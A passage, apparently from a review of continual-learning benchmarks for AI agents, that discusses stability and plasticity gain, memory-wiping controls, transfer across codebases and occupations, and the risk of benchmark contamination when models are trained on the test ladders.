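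Asawa and colleagues split gain into two parts. Stability is the gain on the first problem after the environment changes, when only older experience can help, and plasticity is the gain on the remaining problems. GPT-5.4 with full context and ACE showed almost no stability, so nearly all their gain came on the later problems. However, few problems test stability, and in the database task only question 21 comes right after a change.

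The bug-fixing task could provide a better test. After nine bugs in one project, the agent moves on to ten in another, where knowing the first project's files doesn't help. At that point, researchers could copy the agent, wipe the copy's memory, and compare the two on the second project. If the agent that kept its memory did better, that would be evidence of transfer to a new codebase, though not to a new kind of work.

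The Exam is better suited to testing transfer between fields because an agent keeps its memory as it moves between occupations. But without the memory-wiping control, a high score on a later ladder could mean that the ladder was easy or that the model already knew the subject. Zhao and colleagues place adapting to unfamiliar fields third in a hierarchy of five learning abilities, and say current agents are only beginning to show the second.

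Other benchmarks test parts of this. Zhao and colleagues describe LifelongAgentBench, which measures transfer between related tasks in databases, operating systems and knowledge graphs, and SkillFlow, in which agents reuse skills within families of similar tasks. *From Storage to Experience* (2026), a survey of agent memory, cites a 2025 evaluation by Wei and coauthors that tests whether experience transfers to a diverse range of other tasks. Epoch AI's *CL-bench* page describes a benchmark with a confusingly similar name, which tests whether models can use new knowledge supplied in their context, such as the rules of an invented game. The model receives this knowledge instead of discovering it through experience.

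Zhao and colleagues also suggest using the Exam to train language models to learn better. A model trained on its ladders could no longer be fairly tested on them, because it might pass by remembering the assignments, and this would not be evident from its scores. Gain offers some protection, since a model that had memorised the answers would also do well without its memory, leaving less room for experience to help. Anyone who trains on the Exam would need to hold out some ladders, and preferably whole occupations, to test whether the model had become better at learning unfamiliar work.
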